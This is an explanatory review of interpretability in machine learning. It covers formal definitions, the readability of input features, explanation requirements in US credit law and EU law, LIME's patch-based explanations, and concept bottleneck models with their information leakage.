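Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to state the demand mathematically. They argue that no one can learn from existing definitions how to build an interpretable model, and propose defining interpretability through symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves some property the same. For example, rotating a circle doesn't change its shape.

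Their first symmetry, inference equivariance, is about whether a person can predict the model's output. It requires a translation between the model's terms and the person's. There are then two ways to get from an input to an answer in the person's terms:

- Translate the input first, and let the person reason. Someone translates x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 3 into an income of $50,000 and a debt of $20,000. The applicant, who knows that the bank uses 3a − 2b and a cutoff of 8, predicts approval.
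- Run the model first, and translate the output. The model gives 11, which translates to "approved".

If the two routes lead to the same answer for every possible input, mathematicians say that the diagram of the routes commutes. The person can then simulate the model, even if the raw inputs aren't readable, as long as there is a suitable translation.

Barbiero and colleagues add three more symmetries because this one leaves problems open. The first problem is the number of inputs to check. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. (They say this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is wrong, since the usual estimate is around 10⁸⁰, but a billion checks a second would still take 40 trillion years.)

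Information invariance simplifies the task by replacing the input X with a much simpler summary Z that keeps everything relevant to the output Y. In symbols, I(Y; X | Z) = 0, which means that someone who knows Z learns nothing more about Y from X. The bank's analyst does this by reducing twelve payslips and a credit file to two numbers. The analyst can leave out the employer's name because it doesn't affect the score.

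The second problem is that some translations are wrong. Concept closure invariance requires a translation to preserve meaning, so that the translated word applies to the same things as the original. "Noir" is a correct translation of "black", but "un" is not. Similarly, the bank couldn't translate x₂ as "savings", because someone with a high income and no debts has a high x₂ even if they spend every dollar they earn.

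A person may be able to predict a model's outputs without understanding how it behaves. Structural invariance requires the model to have a form that its user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a student who can reason only about linear models and a researcher who can also reason about quadratic ones. A quadratic model would be interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

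This explains why they disqualify decision trees that work on pixels. For example, a tree might call a photograph a cat if the red value at one point is above 112 and the blue value at another is below 40. The tree is easy to follow, and both tests have an exact meaning. But people don't use the amount of red at a single point to tell cats from dogs, so the test doesn't translate into any familiar concept. The tree therefore fails the third symmetry, even though a person who had the pixel values could predict every output.

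Barbiero and colleagues also discuss the view, which they attribute to Murphy, that interpretability will never have a universal mathematical definition because it depends on the user and the task. They answer that three of their four symmetries refer explicitly to a human user. That makes the definition general, but anyone who applies it still has to specify which models the user can reason about, and the framework takes this as given. They also only hypothesize that four symmetries are enough, and they ask other researchers to check whether the properties people want from interpretable models follow from these four.

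The number changed within the year. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, use three symmetries, and predicting the output is no longer one of them. They start from a user who has a vocabulary, a way of judging how well each word applies, and limited time or computing power. For such a user, they require that:

- the model's concepts move in the same direction as the user's, so that a change that makes an apple rounder to the user also raises the model's score for roundness;
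- the output changes only when a shared concept changes, so that turning an apple upside down doesn't affect whether the model calls it an apple;
- the model combines concepts in ways that the user can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

A bank that labelled x₁ "income" would violate the first requirement. If an applicant earns $10,000 more and pays off $20,000 of debt, their income rises but x₁ falls. The requirement covers only the direction of a change, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that a user could calculate the score.

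These requirements are an example for one kind of user. Different premises would produce a different theory, much as changing Euclid's postulates produces a different geometry. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a mathematical property that can be measured without a user study once people have agreed on the premises, though the choice of premises still depends on the users.

In their comparison of existing methods, linear regression and decision trees have none of the three symmetries. Nothing in these models ensures that the inputs match the user's concepts, so users have to assume that they do. This assumption is usually reasonable for income and debt, though an applicant could still take "income" to mean take-home pay when the bank means pay before tax. The comparison concerns what a method guarantees, so a particular linear model can still be easy for a particular person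 to understand.

### The case for separating form from meaning

Physicists often work with formulas whose form they understand better than the reasons behind it. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use two words for the two kinds of understanding. Interpretability is the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. Explainability is the ability to connect that understanding to existing knowledge of the subject. (This is not the common usage in which "explainability" refers to post-hoc explanations.)

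They call interpretability "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic". Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1, in the same units. Even without data, a reader can also see from the formula that the force grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, and so avoid using the formula there.

One proposed example of a model that is interpretable but not fully explainable is the set of formulas astronomers use for the density of dark matter haloes, the clouds of unseen matter around galaxies. The formulas are simple, and astronomers know how each parameter changes the curve. They fit the parameters to simulations but can't explain why the curve has that shape.

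Under these definitions, the three versions of the loan formula are about equally interpretable, but the third is not explainable until someone identifies x₁ and x₂. The distinction lets people say exactly what the third version lacks, which simply calling it uninterpretable does not.

Gambhir and colleagues still give meaning a role in interpretability. They say that assigning meaning to a model's parts is one way people approximate what it does. For example, once physicists call the gravitational constant the "strength of gravity", they can estimate how a system would change without a detailed calculation. They also say that fully understanding a model relies partly on documentation and access. A bank that hides what x₁ and x₂ stand for has left part of its model undocumented, so even by their standards the third version arguably loses some interpretability.

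Räz reaches a similar position by distinguishing between understanding a model and using the model to understand the world. Räz places the flu example and Lipton's point about engineered inputs in the second category, and sets both aside to study the function itself.

This works better for the flu example than for engineered inputs. Whether vaccines prevent flu is a question about the world, but whether x₂ stands for income minus debt depends on what the bank put into its formula. Someone could know what x₂ stands for without having any idea whether income minus debt predicts repayment. Knowing what a function's inputs refer to therefore falls between understanding the function and understanding the world.

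Räz's own reasons for studying the function suggest that the meaning of the inputs matters too. One is that people need to know what a model predicts before they can challenge predictions that affect them. An applicant who has only the formula 0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ understands the function as well as anyone, but doesn't know how it treats people who earn more or owe less.

### Readable inputs don't reveal how the world works

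Supporters of readable inputs sometimes hope to learn about the world from a model. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to this is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents, which she calls "link uncertainty", rather than the model's complexity. A scientist might therefore learn much more from an opaque model with enough of this evidence than from a readable model without it. Räz and Beisbart have disputed Sullivan's claim that people already understand machine-learning models well enough to use them in this way.

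Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an explanation of a model doesn't necessarily describe how the phenomenon works, even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation is perfectly faithful to the model. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match what happened, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model reaches its answer through the same process that produces the outcome in the world.

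Suppose people repay loans because they have secure jobs, which tend to come with high incomes and low debts. The bank doesn't record job security, but the formula 3a − 2b could still predict repayment very well. "Each extra $10,000 of income adds 3 points" would accurately describe the formula, but a raise in an insecure job wouldn't make anyone more likely to repay.

The recoded formula also shows this problem. The version with a and b and the version with u and v make identical predictions, so they are equally reliable, and an accurate description of either is faithful. But the first divides the score into income and debt, and the second divides it into their sum and difference. If one of these pairs is closer to what drives repayment, neither reliability nor faithfulness can show which.

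Oh and Jin say that to learn about a phenomenon from an explanation of a model, scientists need support from outside the model, such as independent theory, evidence from similar systems whose structure they already know, or experiments on the phenomenon itself. Without that support, Oh and Jin don't think a faithful explanation of a reliable model even counts as a serious hypothesis. They apply the same argument to detailed accounts of a network's internals, because these also describe the network rather than the world.

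This weakens one argument for readable inputs, because a model can have them and still not show what causes the outcome. But it also gives scientists a reason to want them. An economist who is told that "x₂ matters more than x₁" can't compare that finding with other research on borrowers without knowing that x₂ is income and x₁ is debt.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

Barbiero and colleagues would say that the unnamed version of the loan formula isn't interpretable for the applicant, while Gambhir and colleagues would call it interpretable but not explainable. They could still agree on all the facts, including that the applicant can do the arithmetic but doesn't know what the inputs are. This part of the dispute is about words, and it disappears if people say which kind of understanding they mean.

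Some of it remains, because a model's form depends on how someone encodes its inputs. The loan formula stayed just as simple when the analyst replaced a and b with u and v, but the small decision tree from the same example would become more complicated. The tree refuses anyone with b above 3 and approves the rest if a is at least 4. In terms of u and v, these tests become u − v > 6 and u + v ≥ 8. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, so it can't make either comparison in one step. It would need many small tests to approximate each one, and most people would find the result much harder to read.

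This doesn't contradict Gambhir and colleagues, since people can see that one tree is smaller than the other without knowing anything about lending. But it means that people have to decide what counts as an input before they can judge how simple a model is. The model s = w is trivial if its input is w, the output of the huge network, but it is as complicated as that network if its input is whatever went into the network. It is sensible to count every step from the original records as part of the model.

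Inputs that someone has hidden also differ from inputs that people don't think in. The bank can fix the unnamed formula by publishing two short definitions. A reader of the tree that sorts photographs already knows exactly what each pixel value measures, but still can't connect it to cats. Barbiero and colleagues are right that such a tree gives a person no reasons they would recognise, but it is misleading to say that nobody can understand the tree.

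A person can understand a function without understanding its inputs, but needs to know what the inputs stand for to understand what the function does to an applicant or a patient. A reliable translation of the inputs is enough, provided it is available to the person who needs it.

### Which purposes need readable inputs?

A tester can check that two programs compute the same function without readable inputs. If both programs use a weighted sum of two inputs with no constant, it is enough to compare their scores for two applicants whose inputs aren't in the same proportion. The applicant with $50,000 of income and $20,000 of debt scores 11 under both the original and the recoded formula, and the one with $30,000 and $40,000 scores 1 under both, so the formulas agree for everybody. The tester could run this check on the bank's files without learning what x₁ and x₂ are.

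Physicists have a similar need when they train a network to imitate a slow simulation. Gambhir and colleagues accept a black box for this, as long as it accurately reproduces the simulation's results. Because no one can test a large network on every input, they also want physicists to know where the network is reliable, for example by testing it in extreme conditions. Choosing those conditions takes some knowledge of what the inputs mean.

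Spotting a spurious cue nearly always requires readable inputs. In the pneumonia model that Lipton describes, a doctor can see that something is wrong if asthma appears to lower the risk of death. If the input were labelled only x₁₇, the doctor would have no reason to object. The doctor must also be able to see asthma's effect in the model and know enough medicine to find it odd.

Readable inputs are a drawback when people have a reason to game the model. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to FICO's credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. Their score rises although they are no more able to repay. A bank might hide its inputs to prevent this, but then applicants with a legitimate complaint couldn't see them either.

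An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs readable inputs most of all. Suppose the one with $30,000 of income and $40,000 of debt really earns $60,000, but the analyst missed six of the twelve payslips. The applicant will notice the mistake immediately if the bank says it used an income of $30,000. But if it says only that x₁ was 7 and x₂ was −1, they can't tell that the correct values are 10 and 2, or that they should have scored 10 and got the loan. Catching the mistake doesn't require understanding the formula, so it would be just as easy if the bank used a large neural network, as long as income was still an input and the bank told them the figure it used.

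## What do users and the law require of the inputs named in an explanation?

If people need to know what a model's inputs stand for, those who use models at work should have trouble with explanations that name inputs they don't use in their own reasoning. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) report this problem in all five fields where they had built or explained models for experts.

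### What confused people at work

The clearest case is child welfare. The team spent a year with social workers and social scientists in American counties that screen reports of possible child abuse. For each report, a model gives a risk score from 1 to 20, and a screener decides whether to open an investigation. The model is a lasso regression, a weighted sum in which training pushes the weights of less useful inputs to zero. It takes more than 400 inputs, which people made by hand from demographic data, criminal records and earlier referrals.

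In user studies, screeners saw the score along with a feature attribution showing how much each input had contributed to it. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the inputs, and much less from the model or the type of explanation, even though people had chosen the inputs and written them in English. Some inputs were worded awkwardly, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others were easy to read but seemed to have nothing to do with abuse, such as whether the family received food aid.

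The experts in the other four fields had different complaints:

- Security analysts used a model that looks for infected computers. It took summaries of network activity, such as the number of failed requests for web addresses. The analysts got more use out of the raw logs, because they had to investigate the specific addresses anyway.
- Six clinicians, with an average of 17.5 years of experience, used models that predict complications after heart surgery. They found some summary inputs, such as a patient's average pulse, less useful than the recorded signal.
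- Satellite engineers were confused when a tool filled gaps in sensor data with estimates and didn't mark them as estimates.
- People who run online courses wanted more summarising. They preferred broad ideas like "participation" to separate counts of homework attempts and hours of video, as long as they could see how someone had calculated them.

So no single level of detail suits everyone, because the clinicians wanted the data behind an average and the course staff wanted the data combined for them.

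This is good evidence that unclear inputs cause problems in practice, since people with very different jobs had similar trouble. It is much weaker evidence of how serious those problems are. The child welfare model was a weighted sum, and the screeners saw one contribution for each input, so there was little else to confuse them. Zytek and colleagues also don't compare the decisions of screeners who saw clear inputs with those of screeners who saw confusing ones. To measure the difference, researchers would need to show the same predictions to randomly assigned groups and vary only the wording. Nearly all of these users were also professionals. A family under investigation or a refused loan applicant may know much less about the subject and need something different.

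Before 2022, few researchers had tested inputs on people. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals for machine-learning papers since 2015 that mention interpretable features, or a similar phrase, and found 106. Only 30 of the 106 defined or measured, even briefly, what made an input interpretable, though 49 proposed ways to produce such inputs. Seven of the definitions counted an input as interpretable if a person had chosen or made it, or if it resembled one that a person would choose. The child welfare inputs would meet those definitions.

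Only one of the 106 papers measured interpretability with users. In that study, 35 online workers received the definition and formula of each input and were asked to calculate its value from new data. In a separate study, people tried to identify objects in images using only the parts that either other people or a model had treated as most important. The results suggest that the parts people choose are not necessarily more helpful than those a model chooses.

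### Six ways for an input to be clear

Zytek and colleagues conclude that "interpretable" is too vague a word for inputs, and split it into several properties. These six matter most to people reading an explanation:

| Property | What it requires | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes the user knows | "Mother is missing date of birth" | "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | The phrasing most natural to the user | "Gender: male" | "Gender is male: TRUE" |
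| Understandable | A real-world quantity the user can reason about | Age | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | A reason to think the input is related to the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed | The car's colour |
| Trackable | A link to the raw data | Average pulse, shown with the recorded signal | An estimate that nobody has marked as one |
| Simulatable | Enough information to recalculate the input | "Total miles travelled per year" | "Yearly miles travelled", which could be a total or an average |

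(Simulatability here concerns how someone calculated an input. In earlier sections it concerned the calculation that a whole model performs.)

An input can be understandable without being meaningful. One expert noticed that the child welfare model treated two parents' missing dates of birth as a sign of much lower risk, and said "I can't imagine" that this was protective. A missing date of birth is easy to understand, but it's hard to see why it would make a child safer. One possible explanation for the pattern is that an agency has incomplete records on families it has rarely dealt with. A meaningful input can also be hard to understand. People expect horsepower to affect a car's top speed, but if an analyst rescales it so that the average car has a value of zero, most people can't interpret a value of 0.4.

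An analyst can fix the rescaled horsepower by converting it back, but rewording won't help with the missing dates of birth, because the screener understands that input and objects to how the model uses it. Leaving that input out would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful, and the screener would lose a useful warning. The analyst could instead retrain the model without the input, but Zytek and colleagues point out that a model restricted to inputs people already find meaningful can't reveal anything unexpected and may be less accurate.

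### Turning inputs back into something readable

Many inputs are readable until an analyst prepares them for a model. Zytek and colleagues argue that explanations need transformations that make inputs readable, and they demonstrate several using data on 30-metre squares of forest in Colorado.

One square has an elevation of 3,179 metres, which the model receives as the standardised value 0.784. An explanation can convert this back to metres or report the ecological zone at that height, "subalpine". The square is also 450 metres from water horizontally and 56 metres vertically, which an explanation can combine into a single distance of about 453 metres. The model takes the wilderness area as four yes-or-no inputs, one for each area, but a reader needs only the area's name.

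Converting 0.784 to 3,179 metres loses no information, because only the units change. Reporting the zone, subalpine, does lose information. A second square, at 3,123 metres, is also subalpine, so someone who sees only the zones can't tell that the model received different values for the two. Combining attributions also loses information. In the bank's loan formula, the applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $20,000 gets 15 points for income and −4 for debt. The bank could report the total, 11 points, as "financial position", which is correct and easy to read but hides that debt counted against the applicant.

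A developer could deliberately hide an input's effect by combining it with other inputs. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts reoffending and raises its risk estimate for black people. If its developer combined race with other inputs under the heading "socioeconomic factors", nobody who read the explanation would see the effect of race.

### A clear label on a misleading number

Two projects from 2026 show how an input's label can fail to describe the number a model receives. Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases. *xMICD* (Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues, 2026) used data from 418,490 emergency department visits. Giving every code its own yes-or-no input took 25,383 inputs. Replacing the codes with a few hundred disease groups greatly shortens the list, but models trained on these groups generally predicted less well.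 ICD2Vec instead turns each code into 1,024 learned numbers. Models predicted well from these, but none of the numbers has a medical meaning.

Their own method keeps the disease groups but replaces "yes" and "no" with a measure of similarity. Suppose ICD2Vec rates a diagnosis's similarity to groups A, B and C as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The method rescales these so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0. If a patient has several diagnoses, the method keeps the highest value for each group. Models that used these values predicted about as well as models that used ICD2Vec, except when there were only 31 groups.

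Vatiwutipong and colleagues rated the new inputs on five of the properties in the table, and counted them as readable because each is named after a disease group. But the patient in the example scores 0.5 for group B without having any disease in it. In one version of the method, which uses individual codes instead of groups, the code for "Do Not Resuscitate" was among the inputs with the most influence on predicted deaths in intensive care. A high value means that the patient's diagnoses resemble that code in the learned numbers, not that the patient has such an order. Vatiwutipong and colleagues see this as a way to find hidden clinical patterns, but warn against taking the values literally. A doctor in a hurry could easily make that mistake, and the clear label makes it more likely. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement and don't show how doctors would read the inputs.

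For the second project, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) trained classifiers to detect hateful or offensive posts in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew. They explained the results with two popular attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, which calculate a number for each word and pass the words to a general plotting program. The numbers were right, but the labels were illegible because the commonly used version of the program drew the letters in the wrong order. In Urdu, Arabic and Persian, it also separated letters that should be joined.

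To measure the damage, they ran text-recognition software on the labels of 200 words in each language. The character error rate, where 0 is perfect and near 1 means almost nothing of the word survives, ranged from 0.82 for Arabic to 0.98 for Urdu. A common workaround fixed Arabic, Persian and Hebrew but made Urdu slightly worse. With corrected drawing, the rate fell to about 0.01 for Arabic and Persian, 0.14 for Hebrew and 0.36 for Urdu. Much of the remaining error probably comes from the recognition software, which did no better on larger, clearer images of the same words. A native reader might also cope with scrambled letters better or worse than the software does. A June 2026 update to the plotting program fixed the default labels for Arabic and Persian but broke the workaround, so anyone still using it gets scrambled labels again.

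A moderator with one of these charts has a correct attribution but can't tell which words it refers to. Faithfulness tests would miss this because they check the numbers, not the chart.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

How much the truth of an explanation matters depends partly on what the explanation is for. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, suggest that a service robot may do better to give its user an easily accepted explanation than a true one. For legal compliance, they think people need the true reason.

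American credit law requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. Congress introduced this duty in 1976, and federal rules called Regulation B implement it. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it must name every factor that was a principal reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines the interpretation in detail.

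A lender's explanation must be faithful, so it must name the principal reasons for a refusal even when those are inputs that Zytek and colleagues would not call meaningful. The official interpretation gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

The case for understandable inputs depends more on the purpose of the notice. Shanklin and colleagues say the notice is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, which works only if the stated grounds are the real ones. It is also meant to educate applicants, who should be able to see where they fell short and correct any errors. A notice that gave "x₂ too low" as the reason might be accurate, but it wouldn't educate the applicant. Regulation B also requires specific reasons, so a lender can't just tell an applicant that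 they failed to reach the qualifying score.

The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose how to select the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation, for example, it can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

These methods can give different answers, and the rules allow either one. The applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $40,000 gets 9 points for income and −8 for debt. Suppose that people who just pass average 15 and −6, and that all applicants average 12 and −2. Compared with those who just passed, the applicant is 6 points short on income and 2 short on debt, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, they are 3 points short on income and 6 short on debt, so debt is the main reason.

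The bureau also issued two circulars about complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are hard to explain. In Circular 2023-03, it added that lenders can't pick the closest reason from the bureau's sample form if that doesn't reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew both in 2025, along with much of its other guidance, but the duty remains because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. In April 2026, the bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which had allowed a finding of discrimination based on a practice's results without proof of intent. Shanklin and colleagues note that the new rule kept the notice requirement and the ban on treating applicants differently because of characteristics such as race.

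### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's Court of Justice decided a case about a similar refusal, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

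The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must therefore be both faithful and understandable. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result might be enough.

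The bank could tell the applicant with $30,000 of income and $40,000 of debt that an income of about $53,300 would have been enough with the same debt. The advice from the outsider's small decision tree, to reduce the debt to $30,000, is equally clear, but the tree would fail the Court's test because the bank never applied it.

The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but these were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described them in 2026.

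The EU's AI Act adds rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 sets out the provider's duties to the deployer, such as a bank that buys a scoring model. The bank must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be correct and comprehensible and, where appropriate, specify the input data. The article mainly requires that professionals be able to understand the output and instructions. It doesn't set a separate test of whether the explanation of a particular score is faithful.

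Article 86 gives anyone whom a decision significantly harms the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* says that this right covers decisions in which a person also took part, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made solely by machine. The wording of Article 86 clearly requires an explanation that people can understand. It also implies faithfulness, since a false account wouldn't explain the system's role, but it is less explicit than the American rule about factors "actually considered or scored". Article 86 doesn't require the deployer to list the model's inputs.

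The EU delayed Article 13 in July 2026. Under the amending law (Council of the EU, 2026), it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It had been due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out, and it covered quality management.

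Article 86 kept its original date of 2 August 2026, since its chapter isn't among the exceptions in the amended text that Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces. But its right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the provision that makes credit scoring high-risk, so it is doubtful that someone refused a loan in 2026 can use it. The GDPR right already applies if the decision was fully automated.

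Older models may be exempt even after 2027. Under the amended Act, the rules apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if someone later significantly changes their design. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that keeps its old scoring model unchanged might never have to comply with either article.

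## Can pixels, words and other raw inputs be translated into human concepts?

An analyst can make most tables readable by labelling the columns clearly and undoing any rescaling. But the individual pixels in a photograph mean little to people, so researchers explain image networks in other terms and have to translate between those terms and the pixels.

### LIME: explaining a photograph in patches

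Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the attribution method LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It works with any model, because it only needs to run the model on new inputs. For a photograph, it goes through five steps:

1. A program divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each patch gets a switch, which is 1 if the patch is present and 0 if it is absent. This list of switches is the interpretable representation.
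2. LIME switches off random sets of patches to create variations.
3. It turns each set of switches back into pixels, painting over the absent patches, and records the network's output.
4. It gives more weight to variations that are closer to the original.
5. It fits a weighted sum of a few switches to the recorded outputs. This surrogate is the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of a photograph x is

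ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the network's probability for one class, such as "wolf", and g is a candidate explanation from the permitted set G, in this case weighted sums of switches. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is a varied photograph, and z′ is its list of switches. The closeness weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Ribeiro and colleagues set the complexity penalty Ω to zero if g uses at most K patches and to infinity otherwise, so it only limits the length of the explanation. Finding the best K patches exactly would take too long, so the program picks them with a lasso regression and then fits their weights.

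Suppose a photograph has only two patches, an animal and the snow behind it. The outputs and closeness weights here are invented:

| Animal | Snow | Network's probability of "wolf" | Closeness weight | Surrogate's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.90 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Present | Absent | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Absent | Present | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Absent | Absent | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

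The best fit is about 0.03 + 0.18 × animal + 0.68 × snow. It is least accurate for the blank picture, which counts least. Someone who reads it learns that the network relies mostly on the snow. (With 40 patches there would be more than a trillion variations, so LIME tries only a sample.)

Ribeiro and colleagues tested a similar case on people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, but the increase from 12 to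 25 is large.

A text classifier could tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME also showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from message headers. On web pages about the same subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the web pages.

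### How the patches shape the explanation

Some model behaviour cannot be described in terms of image patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The brown tint covers the whole photograph, so no list of present and absent patches can describe what the model responds to.

Even when patches are suitable, someone has to decide where their edges are and what it means for a patch to be absent. Sokol and Flach argue in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (2020) that these choices determine what question the explanation answers. A program can delete a word from a sentence, but most image networks can't accept a photograph with a hole in it, so LIME has to fill the gap with something. The original LIME paper describes greying patches out, while Sokol and Flach describe LIME as filling each patch with its average colour.

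The average colour of a patch of snow is almost the colour of snow. Suppose that painting over the snow with that colour lowers the probability of "wolf" only from 0.90 to 0.88, and that painting over both patches lowers it to 0.68. The surrogate's weight for snow then falls from 0.68 to 0.02, although the network and the photograph haven't changed, and a reader would conclude that the network ignores the background.

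This happens with real networks too. One classified a photograph as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. When Sokol and Flach filled all but one of the patches with their own average colours, the probability was still 77%, compared with 9% when they used black. They repeated the comparison on 100 photographs with eight ways of colouring patches, and the average colour hid the least information. It hid even less as they divided the photographs into more patches, since small patches tend to be nearly uniform already.

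The other seven ways gave similar results, which suggests that almost any fixed colour is better than the average. But using a fixed colour relies on the network not associating that colour with any class. The patches may also not match anything people recognise, because the program usually draws them along edges. Sokol and Flach say that people or object-recognition software usually draw better patches, though asking people is hard on a large scale.

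Ribeiro and colleagues have evidence that LIME is faithful. They trained models that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME found over 90% of the words that mattered. But those models took the presence of words as their inputs, so there was nothing to translate, and the test supports LIME's sampling and fitting steps but not its use of patches. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue more generally that an explanation is guaranteed to be true of a model only if it comes directly from the model and uses the same inputs.

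### Building the concepts into the model

Another option is to make the model itself use human concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their models grades arthritis from knee x-rays with ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. Another identifies 200 bird species from 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

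If g turns a picture x into concepts and f turns concepts into an answer, the prediction is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, g and f learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ sets how much the concept error counts.

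The bottleneck reduced accuracy little, if at all. On the x-rays, the joint model had a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On the birds, it misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and 24.0% for the independent version. Users can also correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can change that concept and the grade will update.

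The bird results need some caution, however. People had labelled each photograph separately, but Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that all photographs of a species therefore have identical concept labels. A network could get perfect concept scores by recognising the species and outputting its attributes, even when the bird's wings are out of sight.

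### When a concept carries more than its name

Training doesn't ensure that a number labelled "bone spurs" contains information only about bone spurs, though someone who sees the label will assume it does. Researchers call any extra information "leakage".

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested x-ray models that each used a single concept. Models given the radiologists' true value for that concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had to predict the concept from the x-ray, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. Their predictions must have contained something besides the concept, because otherwise they couldn't have been more useful than its true value. The independent and sequential models mostly did about as well as the models given the true value.

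That suggests training the parts separately, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that this isn't enough. They used two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", to predict whether handwritten digits were odd or even. They removed every four and five from the data, so the correct answer for both concepts was always "no" and the model should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%.

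The extra information came from the probabilities. Suppose a network gives one digit a 3% chance of being a four and another a 9% chance. Neither is a four, but the second digit is shaped more like one. The second part of the model can learn to use this difference. Someone who looked only at which concepts predicted the answer would wrongly conclude that being a four is related to whether these digits are odd or even.

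Replacing probabilities with yes-or-no answers removes most of this information but often lowers accuracy. It is also an incomplete fix, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that on simple data, even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a lot about the picture.

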